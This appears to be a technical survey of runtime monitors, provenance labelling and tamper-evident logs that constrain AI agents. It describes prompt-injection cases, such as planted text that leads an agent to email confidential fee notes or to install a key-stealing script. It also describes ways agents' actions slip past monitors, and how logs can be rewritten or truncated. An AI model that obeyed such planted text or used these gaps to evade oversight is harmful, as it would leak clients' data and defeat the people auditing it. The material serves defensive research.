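In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider proved that monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it before a bad one can enforce only *safety properties*. If a run violates a safety property, some finite part of the run already proves the violation. "Never email anyone but counsel" is a safety property, because the first email to the press breaks it whatever happens afterwards.

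"The agent eventually sends counsel the lease" is a different kind of rule, a *liveness property*. No finite part of the run can prove a violation, because the agent might still send the lease later. A monitor can refuse requests indefinitely without making the agent send anything. David and colleagues describe a monitor that refuses single events and lets the run continue, but their theorem doesn't cover liveness either. Monitors that can insert or change actions can enforce some additional rules.

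Not every safety property is enforceable either. "Send the lease by noon on Friday" is a safety property, since a trace that reaches noon without the email proves a violation. But a monitor that can only refuse requests cannot prevent that violation.

David and colleagues explain why no program can inspect arbitrary tools in advance and always determine correctly whether they will ever attempt a forbidden effect. Suppose a tool runs another program and makes a forbidden request if that program ever finishes. Certifying the tool would require determining whether the program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide this. A monitor that runs alongside the tool avoids the problem because it only has to refuse the forbidden request if one arrives, provided the tool has no way around the monitor.

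### Violations prevented and tasks lost

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and ASB, two benchmarks in which attackers plant instructions in material the agent reads. Sankar and colleagues used τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, and DTap, which includes attacks in the agent's own instructions ("direct") and in material it reads ("indirect"). The LeanGuard figures are for runs in which the agent received explanations.

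| System and test | Attacks or breaches without it | With it | Tasks completed without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% of attacks succeed | 1.0% | similar | similar |
| Progent, ASB | 70.3% of attacks succeed | 3.9% | similar | similar |
| LeanGuard, τ²-bench | forbidden calls in at least 28 of 1,390 runs | none | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| LeanGuard, DTap, direct | 57.9% of attacks succeed | 5.9% | 53.1% | 12.5% |
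| LeanGuard, DTap, indirect | 22.3% of attacks succeed | 3.8% | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The attacks that still succeeded against Progent on ASB did so mostly because the model that wrote the policy had permitted the tools they used, whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Hand-written rules reduced the attack success rate to zero.

The 1.0% attack success rate on AgentDojo comes from a deliberately weak setting in which the approver accepted every expansion of the policy. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so reviewing them took little work. When the initial policy stayed fixed, 2.5% of attacks succeeded.

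On τ²-bench, the unguarded agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something. LeanGuard let none through. Agents completed slightly fewer tasks when LeanGuard explained its refusals, a difference that could be due to chance, but completion fell to 68.9% when it gave no explanation, a statistically significant drop. Hong and colleagues did slightly better, with code checks that raised completion or left it unchanged. LeanGuard stopped 164 calls solely because of two rules that are stricter than the benchmark's own policy, which may explain some of the difference.

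The large loss on DTap occurred because Sankar and colleagues let the agents read records but not change anything, so most tasks that required a change failed. In telecoms, where ordinary tasks rarely involve changes, agents completed about 75% of them with or without LeanGuard, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. In the other fields, the low attack success rates partly reflect the ban on changes, and a policy useful enough to deploy would probably stop fewer attacks.

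A monitor can also apply its policy correctly to false evidence. In the τ²-bench runs, another model simulated the screen on which customers confirm an action. It sometimes produced incorrect evidence of consent, and LeanGuard then allowed the call, as its policy required. Sankar and colleagues found such cases when they audited 88 guarded runs that a judging model had flagged. Other flags came from rules they had never translated into code, or from mistakes by the judge.

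### Which parts carry proofs

LeanGuard and Agenra both make their decisions with code written in Lean. Sankar and colleagues proved that LeanGuard allows a call exactly when the call satisfies the formal policy, under a separate mathematical definition of the policy's meaning. The proof doesn't cover the translation of the benchmark's written policy into the formal one, which a language model drafted and people corrected by hand.

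In Agenra, Shivakumar and colleagues proved that no permission exceeds its quota, that a recipient's address can come only from the directory lookup the policy names, and that each approval covers at most one call. These proofs assume that calls run one at a time.

Ordinary Python code translates the Agenra policy, passes each call to the Lean core and then invokes the tool. Shivakumar and colleagues list this code among the parts that users must trust, along with the Lean compiler, the tools' descriptions of their own effects and the directory. If the Python code sent an email to a different address from the one the core had approved, the report would go to the wrong person even though every theorem was still true.

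### Where the check stands, and what gets around it

The soundness theorem depends on complete mediation, and each possible place for a check leaves some effects out.

| Place of the check | What it can examine | What it misses | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | tool names, arguments and the task | actions that run alongside or outlast the step under control | a separate gate that every action must pass |
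| Tool proxy | calls to external tools | tools built into the agent; effects a tool doesn't declare | route built-in tools through the check; test declarations |
| Operating system | files, processes and connections | the content of encrypted requests; work by programs outside the trace | check requests before encryption; block untraced services |
| Network exit | destinations, and full requests if it can decrypt them | changes to local files; shared memory | a sandbox around the agent |
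| The service | the actual operation, whichever client sent it | other services; the task behind the request | close other routes; send the approval with the request |

**In the harness.** Agent frameworks let a user pause a run for approval, cancel it or set a time limit. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether these controls really stop the agent's actions. The frameworks' makers don't formally promise how the controls will behave, so Khan took the expected behaviour from the documentation and the controls' names. No action that the controls cover should happen during a pause. A rejected action should never happen, a resumed run should not repeat an action, and no further action should follow a cancellation or timeout.

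None of the six frameworks he tested met all of these conditions. The six were LangGraph in its Python and JavaScript versions, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. All except CrewAI offer approval before an action, but in those five, pausing for approval stopped only one branch of the work. If an agent requested two emails in the same step, one could go out while the user was still deciding whether to approve the other, and rejecting the run would not recall the email already sent.

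Khan found these faults with small fixed programs, without a language model. He then ran live models on the frameworks, and actions went ahead despite the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. This happened every time a model planned its actions in parallel. On ordinary customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time, so the fault had no effect. An operator could therefore test an agent on such tasks for weeks without finding the fault.

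Khan's fix is a separate program, SoundGate, that must admit every action before it takes effect. It holds actions during a pause, cancels them if they are rejected, discards duplicates and refuses anything that arrives after a cancellation. It blocked every violation he had measured and added about a millisecond to each change. SoundGate also depends on complete mediation, meaning that every action must pass through it. Khan uses the operating system's kernel to enforce this for network traffic, but actions through shared files or memory require a further policy.

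Progent can run as a proxy between the agent and its external tools, so users can add it without changing the agent's code. As a proxy, it can't check tools that the developers built into the agent. Progent can also run inside the agent, where it can check those tools too, but this requires changing the agent's code.

A proxy also depends on an accurate description of each tool. Shivakumar and colleagues tested a batch-deletion tool whose description omitted some of its effects. The monitor approved the call based on that description, and the tool deleted something the policy hadn't covered. The operator can prevent this by comparing each tool's behaviour with its description before use, or by checking the effects at a lower level.

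**At the operating system.** Shell commands are an extreme case of this problem, because the text of a command may reveal almost nothing about its effects. A command that starts a Python script contains the script's name but not the files the script will open or the sites it will contact. If the monitor runs the command to find out, the command may do damage before the monitor can block it.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) solves this by running each command in a disposable layer on top of the file system. The command can read existing files, but its changes go only into the layer. Tether records the command's *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file or connect to a network, and holds outgoing network requests at a local proxy. It uses these records to work out what the command did, then checks that against the policy. If the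 policy permits everything, Tether makes the changes permanent and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

In one example, an agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside site. It then copies a sensitive inventory into the report file and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second.

System calls don't show exactly which data a program used. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats this as a flow of data between them. This avoids missed leaks but blocks some harmless work. On two sets of coding tasks, Tether stopped every attack and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of the benign runs. These figures exclude attacks that broke no rule about data flow and runs with effects Tether couldn't trace, such as database queries or work by programs already running in the background. Sistla and colleagues say Tether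 can detect contact with untraced programs and block it, though an agent that needs a database couldn't then use it.

The operating system is also a poor place to enforce the rule about counsel. It can detect that the agent has connected to the mail service, but encryption hides the recipient. David and colleagues make the same point about web requests, whose type the operating system can't see. They would put the check in the tool itself or in a proxy that handles the request before encryption.

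A firewall or proxy on the only network route out of the agent's environment applies to every program inside it, including scripts the agent has just written. It can reliably block unknown destinations. But it can't distinguish a permitted email from a forbidden one at the same mail service unless it can decrypt the traffic, and it can't stop the agent from deleting local files. A sandbox that limits the agent's access to files can prevent such deletions.

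The mail gateway is the best place to enforce the firm's rule about recipients, because it also covers emails sent with a shell command or a stolen token. But the firm has to block other routes, such as chat, separately, and the gateway can't identify which task an email belongs to unless the request carries an approval.

A check in the harness is still useful alongside one in the gateway, because it can reject a request earlier and give the agent a better explanation. He and Yu expect organisations to keep some emergency accounts whose credentials bypass the broker. They require separate authentication and auditing for these accounts and place them outside the agent's path, so the agent must have no way to obtain the credentials.

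## Harm through permitted actions, and rules that track where data came from

In 1988 Norm Hardy described a fault in a compiler on a shared commercial computer system. The compiler could write to its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Customers could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One customer named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it replaced the billing records with debugging output. Hardy called such a program a *confused deputy*, a program that has legitimate authority and uses it for someone who lacks that authority.

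The system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write to the directory but didn't check who had chosen the file. An AI agent is in much the same position, since it uses its owner's credentials while acting on text that may come from anyone. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) calls agents confused deputies "by construction".

### A permitted email with the wrong attachment

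Suppose the document agent's matter folder contains the signed lease and the firm's private notes on a dispute over outside counsel's fees. It also contains a document from an outsider, with planted text that says counsel needs the notes. The user asks the agent to send the lease to counsel, and the agent sends the notes instead.

The policy from the previous section allows this email because it doesn't limit which files in the folder the agent may attach. The soundness theorem still holds, because the email satisfies the contract. The firm could add a rule that permits only the lease as an attachment, but that works only when the user names the file. If the user asks the agent to send counsel whatever she needs to advise on the rent, the agent has to choose which files to send.

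On another day, a partner might want to send counsel the notes, perhaps to settle the dispute. The mail gateway would receive a request with the same tool, recipient and attachment as the manipulated one. The requests differ only in who chose the attachment, and neither request records that.

Permitted steps can also add up to a forbidden result. If a rule bans attaching the notes, the agent can still read them, summarize the whole folder and email the summary to counsel. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) gives an example from software development. An agent sets up a code repository by following a guide that an attacker wrote. One step is to install a small script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. Honest guides often include this step, but this script tries to send out a private key when it runs. A monitor that has to allow or refuse the script when the agent writes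 it has no evidence yet that anything is wrong.

### Permission that depends on who could write the data

Hardy's remedy was for the customer to give the compiler permission to write to the file along with the file's name, so that the compiler would write debugging output with the customer's authority instead of its own. The equivalent for agents is to make permission depend on *provenance*, the record of where data came from and who could have written it.

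Iyer and Suresh Babu propose a simple version that keeps risky tools off the model's list until the system has recorded certain facts, such as that the user has confirmed a recipient. Only trusted sources, such as a confirmation screen or a verification service, can record those facts, so text in an email can't unlock a tool. On the benchmark they built, no planted instruction led an agent to call a risky tool that was still locked, and the result held for seven commercially hosted models. The defence failed when they let planted text record the facts itself.

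Their method doesn't cover misuse of a tool after the user has legitimately unlocked it. In the fee notes example, the user authorised an email to counsel, so the system can stop that email only by tracking where the choice of attachment came from.

### FIDES, step by step

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that labels every piece of data an agent handles. One label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and another lists the people who may read it.

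When the agent combines data, FIDES combines the labels. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text based on both. For data z derived from x and y, the rule is

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y),

where ℓ is the label and ⊔ gives the least restrictive label that respects both.

Nobody can reliably trace which parts of a context influenced a model's output, so FIDES gives the output the combined label of everything in the context. A single untrusted document therefore makes every later decision untrusted.

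Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a later paper from the same group, write the test as follows. The decision to call tool f has a label ℓ, and each argument has a label ℓᵢ. The policy sets a limit π_f for the decision and πᵢ for each argument. The call goes ahead only if

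ℓ ⊑ π_f and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every i,

where ⊑ means "no more restricted than".

Kolluri and colleagues use two main rules. A call with real consequences needs a trusted decision. A call that sends data out needs either a trusted decision or recipients who are all allowed to read the data. These rules distinguish the two otherwise identical emails about the fee notes. When the partner asks for the notes to go to counsel, the decision is trusted and the code allows the email. When the request comes from text planted in the context, the decision is untrusted and counsel isn't on the list of readers, so the code blocks the email.

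With these rules alone, an agent could do little after opening its first untrusted document. FIDES avoids this by keeping untrusted text out of the context. Suppose the user asks for a summary of three documents, to be emailed to counsel:

1. The agent requests the documents. FIDES stores them and puts only a placeholder, such as `#read_file_0`, into the context.
2. The agent asks a separate model, which has no tools, to summarise `#read_file_0`. FIDES stores the summary under another placeholder, `#query_llm_0`, and labels it untrusted.
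3. The agent requests `send_email` with counsel's address and `#query_llm_0` as the text.
4. The code checks the labels. The main model has seen only the user's request and some placeholders, so its decision and the address are trusted. A stricter policy can also require that counsel may read the summary.
5. FIDES replaces the placeholder with the summary and sends the email.

Planted text in a document can still spoil the summary, for instance by making the second model return an empty one. But it can't change the recipient, because the main model never reads the planted text.

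Some tasks require the agent to act on what a document contains, such as emailing counsel if the lease has a break clause. FIDES lets the main model send the separate model a yes-or-no question and receive only the answer. A policy can allow this because one bit is too little to carry an instruction, although an attacker may still be able to flip the answer. The main model can also open a stored document in full, but FIDES treats the model's context as untrusted from then on.

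CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) also keeps untrusted text away from the planning model, which writes a program from the user's request. The system checks security policies as the program runs. Kolluri and colleagues point out that CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return, whereas FIDES lets the agent choose to read a result and accept the restrictions that follow.

FIDES stops forbidden data from being passed on directly, but some information can still leak through the agent's behaviour. If the agent emails counsel only when a confidential file mentions a lawsuit, counsel can learn something about the file from the email's arrival. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would mean blocking almost every outgoing call after the agent had read anything confidential.

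### What the labels cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, with GPT-4o as the model. The percentages are tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Setup | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
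| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Adding label checks to an ordinary agent cut average task completion across the four areas from 84% to 42%. Hiding untrusted text behind placeholders, as FIDES does, raised it to 50%. More capable models use the placeholders better. With OpenAI's o1, the advantage of FIDES over an ordinary agent with label checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

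The zeros are partly a result of the setup. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field in which AgentDojo plants an attack, so the labels were right from the start. They also reviewed by hand the attacks that the benchmark had scored as successful and removed those they thought it had misjudged. FIDES had blocked some of these. Others were actions that the policy permits even when the agent has read untrusted text, such as sending a Slack message that contains no links and reveals nothing confidential. An attacker who wanted only to have such a message sent would have succeeded.

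Much of the lost work is unavoidable under these rules. More than 40% of banking and Slack tasks require the agent to look at data before choosing its next step, compared with 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES is designed to prevent.

Kolluri and colleagues object to the usual way of counting these losses. It treats a task as failed when a check blocks the guarded agent, and compares that agent with an unguarded one that can do anything without asking. In practice, products such as coding assistants ask the user before consequential actions, so Kolluri and colleagues counted how many tasks an agent could finish with no approvals. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asks before every consequential action finished 24.3%, FIDES finished 50.1%, and Prudentia, their extension of FIDES,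 finished 59.1%.

Prudentia gives the model the labels and policies so that the model can take them into account when planning. The system can also prompt the user to *endorse* a piece of untrusted data, which makes the data trusted. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving each action separately. But the user has to read the whole email carefully, because endorsing it would also authorise an eleventh task added by an attacker. The results assume that users catch such additions.

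### Two agents with different permissions

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes a system that splits work between two agents with different credentials. The trusted agent has the user's full access and sees only trusted data. The untrusted agent reads material such as web pages and strangers' emails, and has either no credential or one that reaches only public resources. When the trusted agent needs something from a web page, it sends the untrusted agent a question and the format for the answer, and gets back a placeholder for the answer.

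The two designs differ most when untrusted data is about to affect something important. FIDES blocks the call, whereas Prompt Flow Integrity raises an alert and lets the user decide. It does this when a placeholder appears in the final answer or in a call that the untrusted agent couldn't make itself, and when the trusted agent is about to follow untrusted text as instructions. The alert shows the text, its source and how the agent would use it.

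This also helps against planted material that contains no orders to the agent. Suppose a user asks an agent to find and follow a program's installation guide, and the agent finds a fake one. A model that ignored every instruction hidden in a web page would still follow it, because the user told it to follow the guide. Prompt Flow Integrity would stop and show the user the guide's source.

In AgentDojo tests that included such false information, attacks succeeded in 81% of tasks against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o and in none against Prompt Flow Integrity. In a comparison of designs, the ordinary agent completed 81% of tasks but only 12% without an attack succeeding, while Prompt Flow Integrity completed 62%. On operating-system tasks, completion fell from 89% with the ordinary agent to 68% with Prompt Flow Integrity.

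Kim and colleagues counted an attack as stopped whenever the user saw an alert, so their result of zero successful attacks assumes that the user refuses every malicious request. They acknowledge that real users may approve requests blindly. The system raised an average of 1.5 alerts per AgentDojo task, compared with 4.1 for an agent that asks before every call. Users can also choose to always trust a source, which reduces alerts but lets through anything an attacker later places in that source.

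The models caused about three quarters of the failures on tasks that only the ordinary agent completed, by mishandling the placeholders or asking the untrusted agent badly formed questions. The models were all from 2024, so newer ones may fail fewer tasks. The second agent also made AgentDojo tasks take 63% longer and nearly doubled the text the models processed.

### Withdrawing tools after an untrusted read

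A monitor can also work without detailed labels by taking tools away as soon as the agent reads something untrusted. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proves what security this provides by comparing the agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that the attacker couldn't also learn from the reference agent.

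His theorem covers a monitor that permanently withdraws every tool a planted instruction could call at the first untrusted read. Any plan is then secure in this sense, provided that each planted instruction causes a single call and that neither secrets nor the monitor's replies affect when the model obeys it. The plan must also exist before the agent reads anything untrusted, which excludes agents whose model chooses each call as it goes, such as the document agent.

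The system has to withdraw the agent's sending tool before the agent opens a stranger's email. If the agent still has the tool after reading both the email and a secret, an instruction planted in the email can make it send the secret. Withdrawing the tool after the agent reads the email but before it reads the secret is still too late, because the agent may remember private data from an earlier session.

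For the document agent, this would mean losing the email tool before opening the first document. It could send counsel the lease unread but couldn't send a summary of it. Dongol's criterion doesn't count this loss, because the reference agent loses the tool too. He notes that task completion needs a separate check but gives no figures for it. Costa and colleagues provide the closest measurement, for an ordinary agent with label checks, which can't make most consequential calls after an untrusted read. Its completion rate fell from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking and from 93.3% to 20.0% in Slack.

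### Where provenance runs out

All these designs need correct labels. If the firm marks the matter folder as trusted because only its staff can add files, a draft lease from the other side becomes trusted when a secretary saves it there. FIDES and Prudentia also treat tool descriptions as trusted, so they offer no protection against a malicious description. Text that the agent saves in its own memory must also keep its label from one session to the next.

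Somebody also has to decide which sources are trusted, which calls have consequences and who may read which data. Kim and colleagues suggest that tool developers declare this for their own tools and that an app store review the declarations. That could work for widely used tools, but a tool developer can't know who may read the firm's notes on counsel's fees.

Sometimes an agent needs untrusted data to make its decision. Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, considers an agent that a user asks to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. Planted text in the invoice might instruct the agent to make an additional payment to Mallory or to delete the email. The reference agent would do neither, so Dongol's criterion rejects both. But if the planted text instructs the agent to change the payee to Mallory, the criterion accepts the payment, because whoever wrote the invoice could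 have put Mallory's name in the payee field and the reference agent would have paid her too. Tracking provenance can't fix this, since the user asked for a payment based on the invoice. A firm would need another check, such as a list of approved suppliers that only its finance staff can edit.

Blocking a request can also reveal information. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an agent that requests a colleague's salary record, prompted by planted text. The monitor refuses the request, so the agent receives no data. But the refusal may show that the record exists and is protected, and the agent can mention this in a later message to an outsider. Systems like FIDES label the data that tools return. A refused call returns no data to label, so the later message looks harmless.

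Chinaei's monitor records each refusal and treats the next tool call as possibly influenced by it, so a policy can stop that call if it would send something out. This will also stop some harmless calls that follow a refusal. Chinaei tested the monitor on only three attack scenarios. It blocked all three, while simpler label tracking missed them. This shows that the idea works, but the test doesn't measure how often the monitor would stop harmful calls or block harmless ones.

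An operator can reduce the leak by giving the same answer whether a record is missing or off limits. But this also gives an honest agent less information, and Sankar and colleagues found that agents recover better when a refusal comes with an explanation.

### Holding an action until its consequences show

Hempel and colleagues designed Kairos for cases like the planted script, where the evidence appears only later. The agent runs inside a small virtual machine, and a monitor outside it handles every change to the working folder and every network request. The monitor handles these actions the same way whether they come from a tool call or from a script the agent wrote.

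The monitor refuses any action that a rule forbids. For every other action, it checks whether the values that steer the action, such as a recipient or a command, come from a trusted source, and whether the data may go to the action's destination. It releases the action if both checks succeed and holds it back otherwise.

The agent keeps working in the meantime. A held file change goes into a copy that only the agent can see. A held message waits at the boundary while the agent receives a stand-in reply. In the repository example, the monitor holds the script, the agent saves a version of the code, and the script runs and tries to send out the key. The policy blocks the release of the key. A judge then looks at the whole sequence and discards the script. Tether, described in the previous section, also runs commands in a disposable copy, but it decides after each command, whereas Kairos can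 wait through several steps. The judge has to decide immediately on requests that can't wait, such as fetching a page that the agent needs to read.

The judge is a language model by default, but it can be a person. It decides only on actions the monitor has held, so it can't release anything a rule forbids. But it has to read untrusted text, and an attacker may be able to persuade it. Hempel and colleagues guarantee that nothing leaves the machine before the monitor releases it, provided no other route out exists, but they don't guarantee that the monitor will release only what it should. The monitor identifies trusted values by comparing text, and it can miss confidential data that a manipulated agent has disguised.

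They compared several defences on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 and allowed no human approvals.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% |

When Kairos refused everything it would otherwise have held, about as many attacks succeeded, but it completed only 42.7% of the tasks. The judge therefore doubled the work completed without a measurable loss of security. The Progent paper reports much lower attack rates on the same benchmark, but with different models and settings, so a figure from one test may not apply to another.

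Kairos performed worse in harder conditions. On AgentDyn, whose tasks require the agent to revise its plan as it learns more, 1.7% of attacks succeeded, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 55.5% to 37.1%. Later steps often depended on an action that Kairos was still holding. When an attacking model rewrote its planted text over six rounds to get past the defence, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% against an unguarded agent. These attacks mostly worked on tasks in which the user had told the agent to do what a document said, which the judge treated as permission. The benchmarks only simulate tools, so Hempel and colleagues used an adapter in place of the virtual machine's real boundary. They ran each configuration once.

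### Whether a second model catches what the rules miss

Code can't determine whether a planned email is tactless or whether deleting a folder makes sense for the task, so operators often add a model as a judge alongside fixed rules, hoping each will catch what the other misses. If the rules miss 13.4% of dangerous actions, the judge misses 10.5%, and their mistakes are independent, only about 1.4% of dangerous actions will get past both.

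In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested this on 1,119 labelled agent actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. The rules were 174 text patterns, and the judges were four language models. Seven of the 560, or 1.3%, got past both the rules and the judge in the example above, almost exactly what independence predicts. Judges tend to be wrong about the same actions. If two judges that each missed 10.5% had erred independently, 1.1% would have got past both, but 29 actions, or 5.2%, did.

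Yang converts such results into a number of independent layers,

n = ln P / ln g,

where P is the share of dangerous actions that every layer missed and g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. The rules and the judge come to about 2.1 layers. The two judges come to about 1.3, so the second judge adds much less than a full layer. Three of the four judges came from one company, but a fifth from a third vendor gave the same pattern.

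A gate's accuracy on its own is also a poor guide to how much it adds to other gates. Adding rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate by a fifth, but the new rules caught no actions that a panel of three judges had missed. The original rules did catch some. If a judge referring an action to a person counts as a catch, adding the original rules to each possible panel of three judges caught 31 missed actions in total, while adding the fourth judge instead caught 21. If a referral counts as a miss, the totals are 86 and 22.

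The rules had an advantage on most of these actions because their developers had tuned them on 300 and patched them after testing on another 630. On the remaining 189, which came from areas the rules weren't written for, the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous ones, and adding a judge brought only about half the benefit it would have if the two missed actions independently. Nobody in the test was trying to evade the gates. An attacker who knows both gates can look for actions that both miss, so a low average miss rate gives little protection.

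The rules and the judges also checked only the text of each action. An email to counsel with the fee notes attached would look ordinary, because the text doesn't show who chose the attachment.

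## How a tamper-evident log works

Some harmful emails will get past every check, and the firm must then use its log to find out what the agent did. Suppose the log is the only record of the document agent's email to `press@example.net` on 6 March, and one of the firm's database administrators wants to hide that email. The administrator's chances of success depend on how the firm stores the log and whether anyone outside the firm holds a few bytes of it.

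### Permissions on the log file

Most agents write their log to a simple text file in JSON format, and Pirch and colleagues point out that malicious skills or tools can overwrite it. Operating systems have long offered better protection. On Linux, for example, an administrator can mark a file as append-only, and the operating system enforces this. The firm can also allow only the harness to write to the log, or send the records to write-once storage, where they cannot be changed for a set period.

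These measures can stop a manipulated agent from editing its own log. They are weaker against the database administrator, who may have the rights to remove the append-only mark, edit the file and put the mark back. An auditor who receives the file later can't tell from its contents whether this happened.

### Chaining the records

A *hash function*, H, computes fingerprints like the one the mail gateway makes of each attachment. SHA-256, which most of the systems below use, produces a 32-byte fingerprint for an input of any length. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same fingerprint.

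In a *hash chain*, the fingerprint stored with each record also covers the fingerprint before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ record_i),

where ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Since h₃ depends on h₂, and h₂ on h₁, the last fingerprint depends on every record in the log.

The table shows three records from 6 March, with made-up fingerprints of four characters. The administrator changes the recipient in record 2 to `counsel@example.org`.

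| i | Original record | Stored h_i | h_i recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_file`, attachment | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | `send_email`, `press@example.net`, attachment | a94b | 30d2 |
| 3 | final answer to the user | e05f | 5b88 |

A verifier starts from h₀ and recomputes each fingerprint in turn. Record 1 matches. Record 2 now gives 30d2, but the log contains a94b, so the verifier reports a mismatch. If the administrator also replaces a94b with 30d2, record 2 passes but record 3 fails, because record 3 now gives 5b88 instead of e05f.

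The verifier has to hash exactly the same bytes as the program that wrote the log. JSON allows the same record to list its fields in different orders, which would produce different fingerprints and a false alarm. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a service that authorises agents' tool calls from a separate machine. To avoid false alarms of this kind, the service uses a single fixed way of writing each record. It also numbers the records, so its verifier can report whether the first fault is a missing number, a wrong link to the previous record, or a record that doesn't match its own fingerprint.

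### Rewriting the chain or cutting it short

Computing a hash requires no secret, so the administrator can edit record 2, recompute h₂ and h₃, and store both. The log then contains the fingerprints 7c1e, 30d2 and 5b88, and passes every check. Deleting records 2 and 3 is even easier. The remaining record has a correct fingerprint, and nothing in the log shows that there were ever more.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) says that an auditor can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log. Replaying the chain can rule out truncation only if the auditor already knows how long the log was or what its last fingerprint was.

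A digital signature makes rewriting harder. The program that writes the log signs each fingerprint with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An administrator without the private key can't sign the fingerprint 5b88. But the program needs the key for every new record, so an attacker who takes over its machine can usually get the key and sign a new history. Signatures also don't show whether someone has cut records off the end of the log, because the signatures on the remaining records are still valid.

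### Keys that the machine erases

In 1997 Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined a property called *forward integrity*: an attacker who takes over the machine today can't undetectably change what it wrote yesterday. In 1998 Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, described a cheap way to achieve this by replacing the key after every record. In simplified form, it works as follows:

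1. The machine and a trusted outsider share a secret key, K₁.
2. The machine writes record 1 and adds a tag computed from the record and K₁. Only someone with K₁ can compute or check this tag.
3. The machine computes the next key, K₂ = H(K₁), and erases K₁.
4. It uses K₂ for record 2, then replaces it with K₃ = H(K₂), and so on.

An attacker who arrives after record 3 finds only K₄. Since nobody can practically run H backwards, the attacker can't recover K₂, which they would need to forge a tag for an edited record 2. The attacker can delete records 2 and 3, but then the log has to end at record 1, because a replacement for record 2 would also need K₂. A verifier might accept the shortened log unless they know that the machine kept working after record 1.

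The attacker can still forge everything from record 4 onwards, because they can derive all the later keys from K₄. In a 2006 mailing-list post, *Interesting bit of a quote*, Travis H. quotes Kelsey's own caveat that such logs work only if the machine records events truthfully when it writes them.

The trusted outsider is also a weak point, because anyone who holds K₁ can compute every later key and forge the whole log. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter pointed out in 2012 that logs with secret keys therefore don't suit public audits, while the versions that use signatures take more computation to write and verify. And if the operator generated K₁, nobody else can be sure that the operator erased it. Forward integrity protects the firm's old records from an intruder, but a firm that kept K₁ could still forge them without its clients being able to tell. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a design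 for recording agents' actions and human approvals, makes the same point about append-only logs: if the organisation that runs the agent also runs the log, a reader still has to trust that organisation.

### Giving a checkpoint to a witness

The firm can reduce this need for trust by regularly giving an outsider a *checkpoint*, a signed statement of the log's record count and latest fingerprint. An outsider who stores checkpoints is a *witness*.

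Suppose the firm sends a witness the checkpoint (3, e05f) on the evening of 6 March. The next day, the administrator edits record 2 and recomputes the chain. The hash at record 3 is now 5b88, which doesn't match the checkpoint. If the administrator deletes records 2 and 3 instead, the log has fewer records than the three in the checkpoint. To change the records and still match the checkpoint, the administrator would have to find a different three-record history that produces e05f, which would mean breaking the hash function.

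The witness never needs to see the records, so the firm can use one without disclosing anything about its clients. But the witness's numbers expose the change only if somebody compares them with the log.

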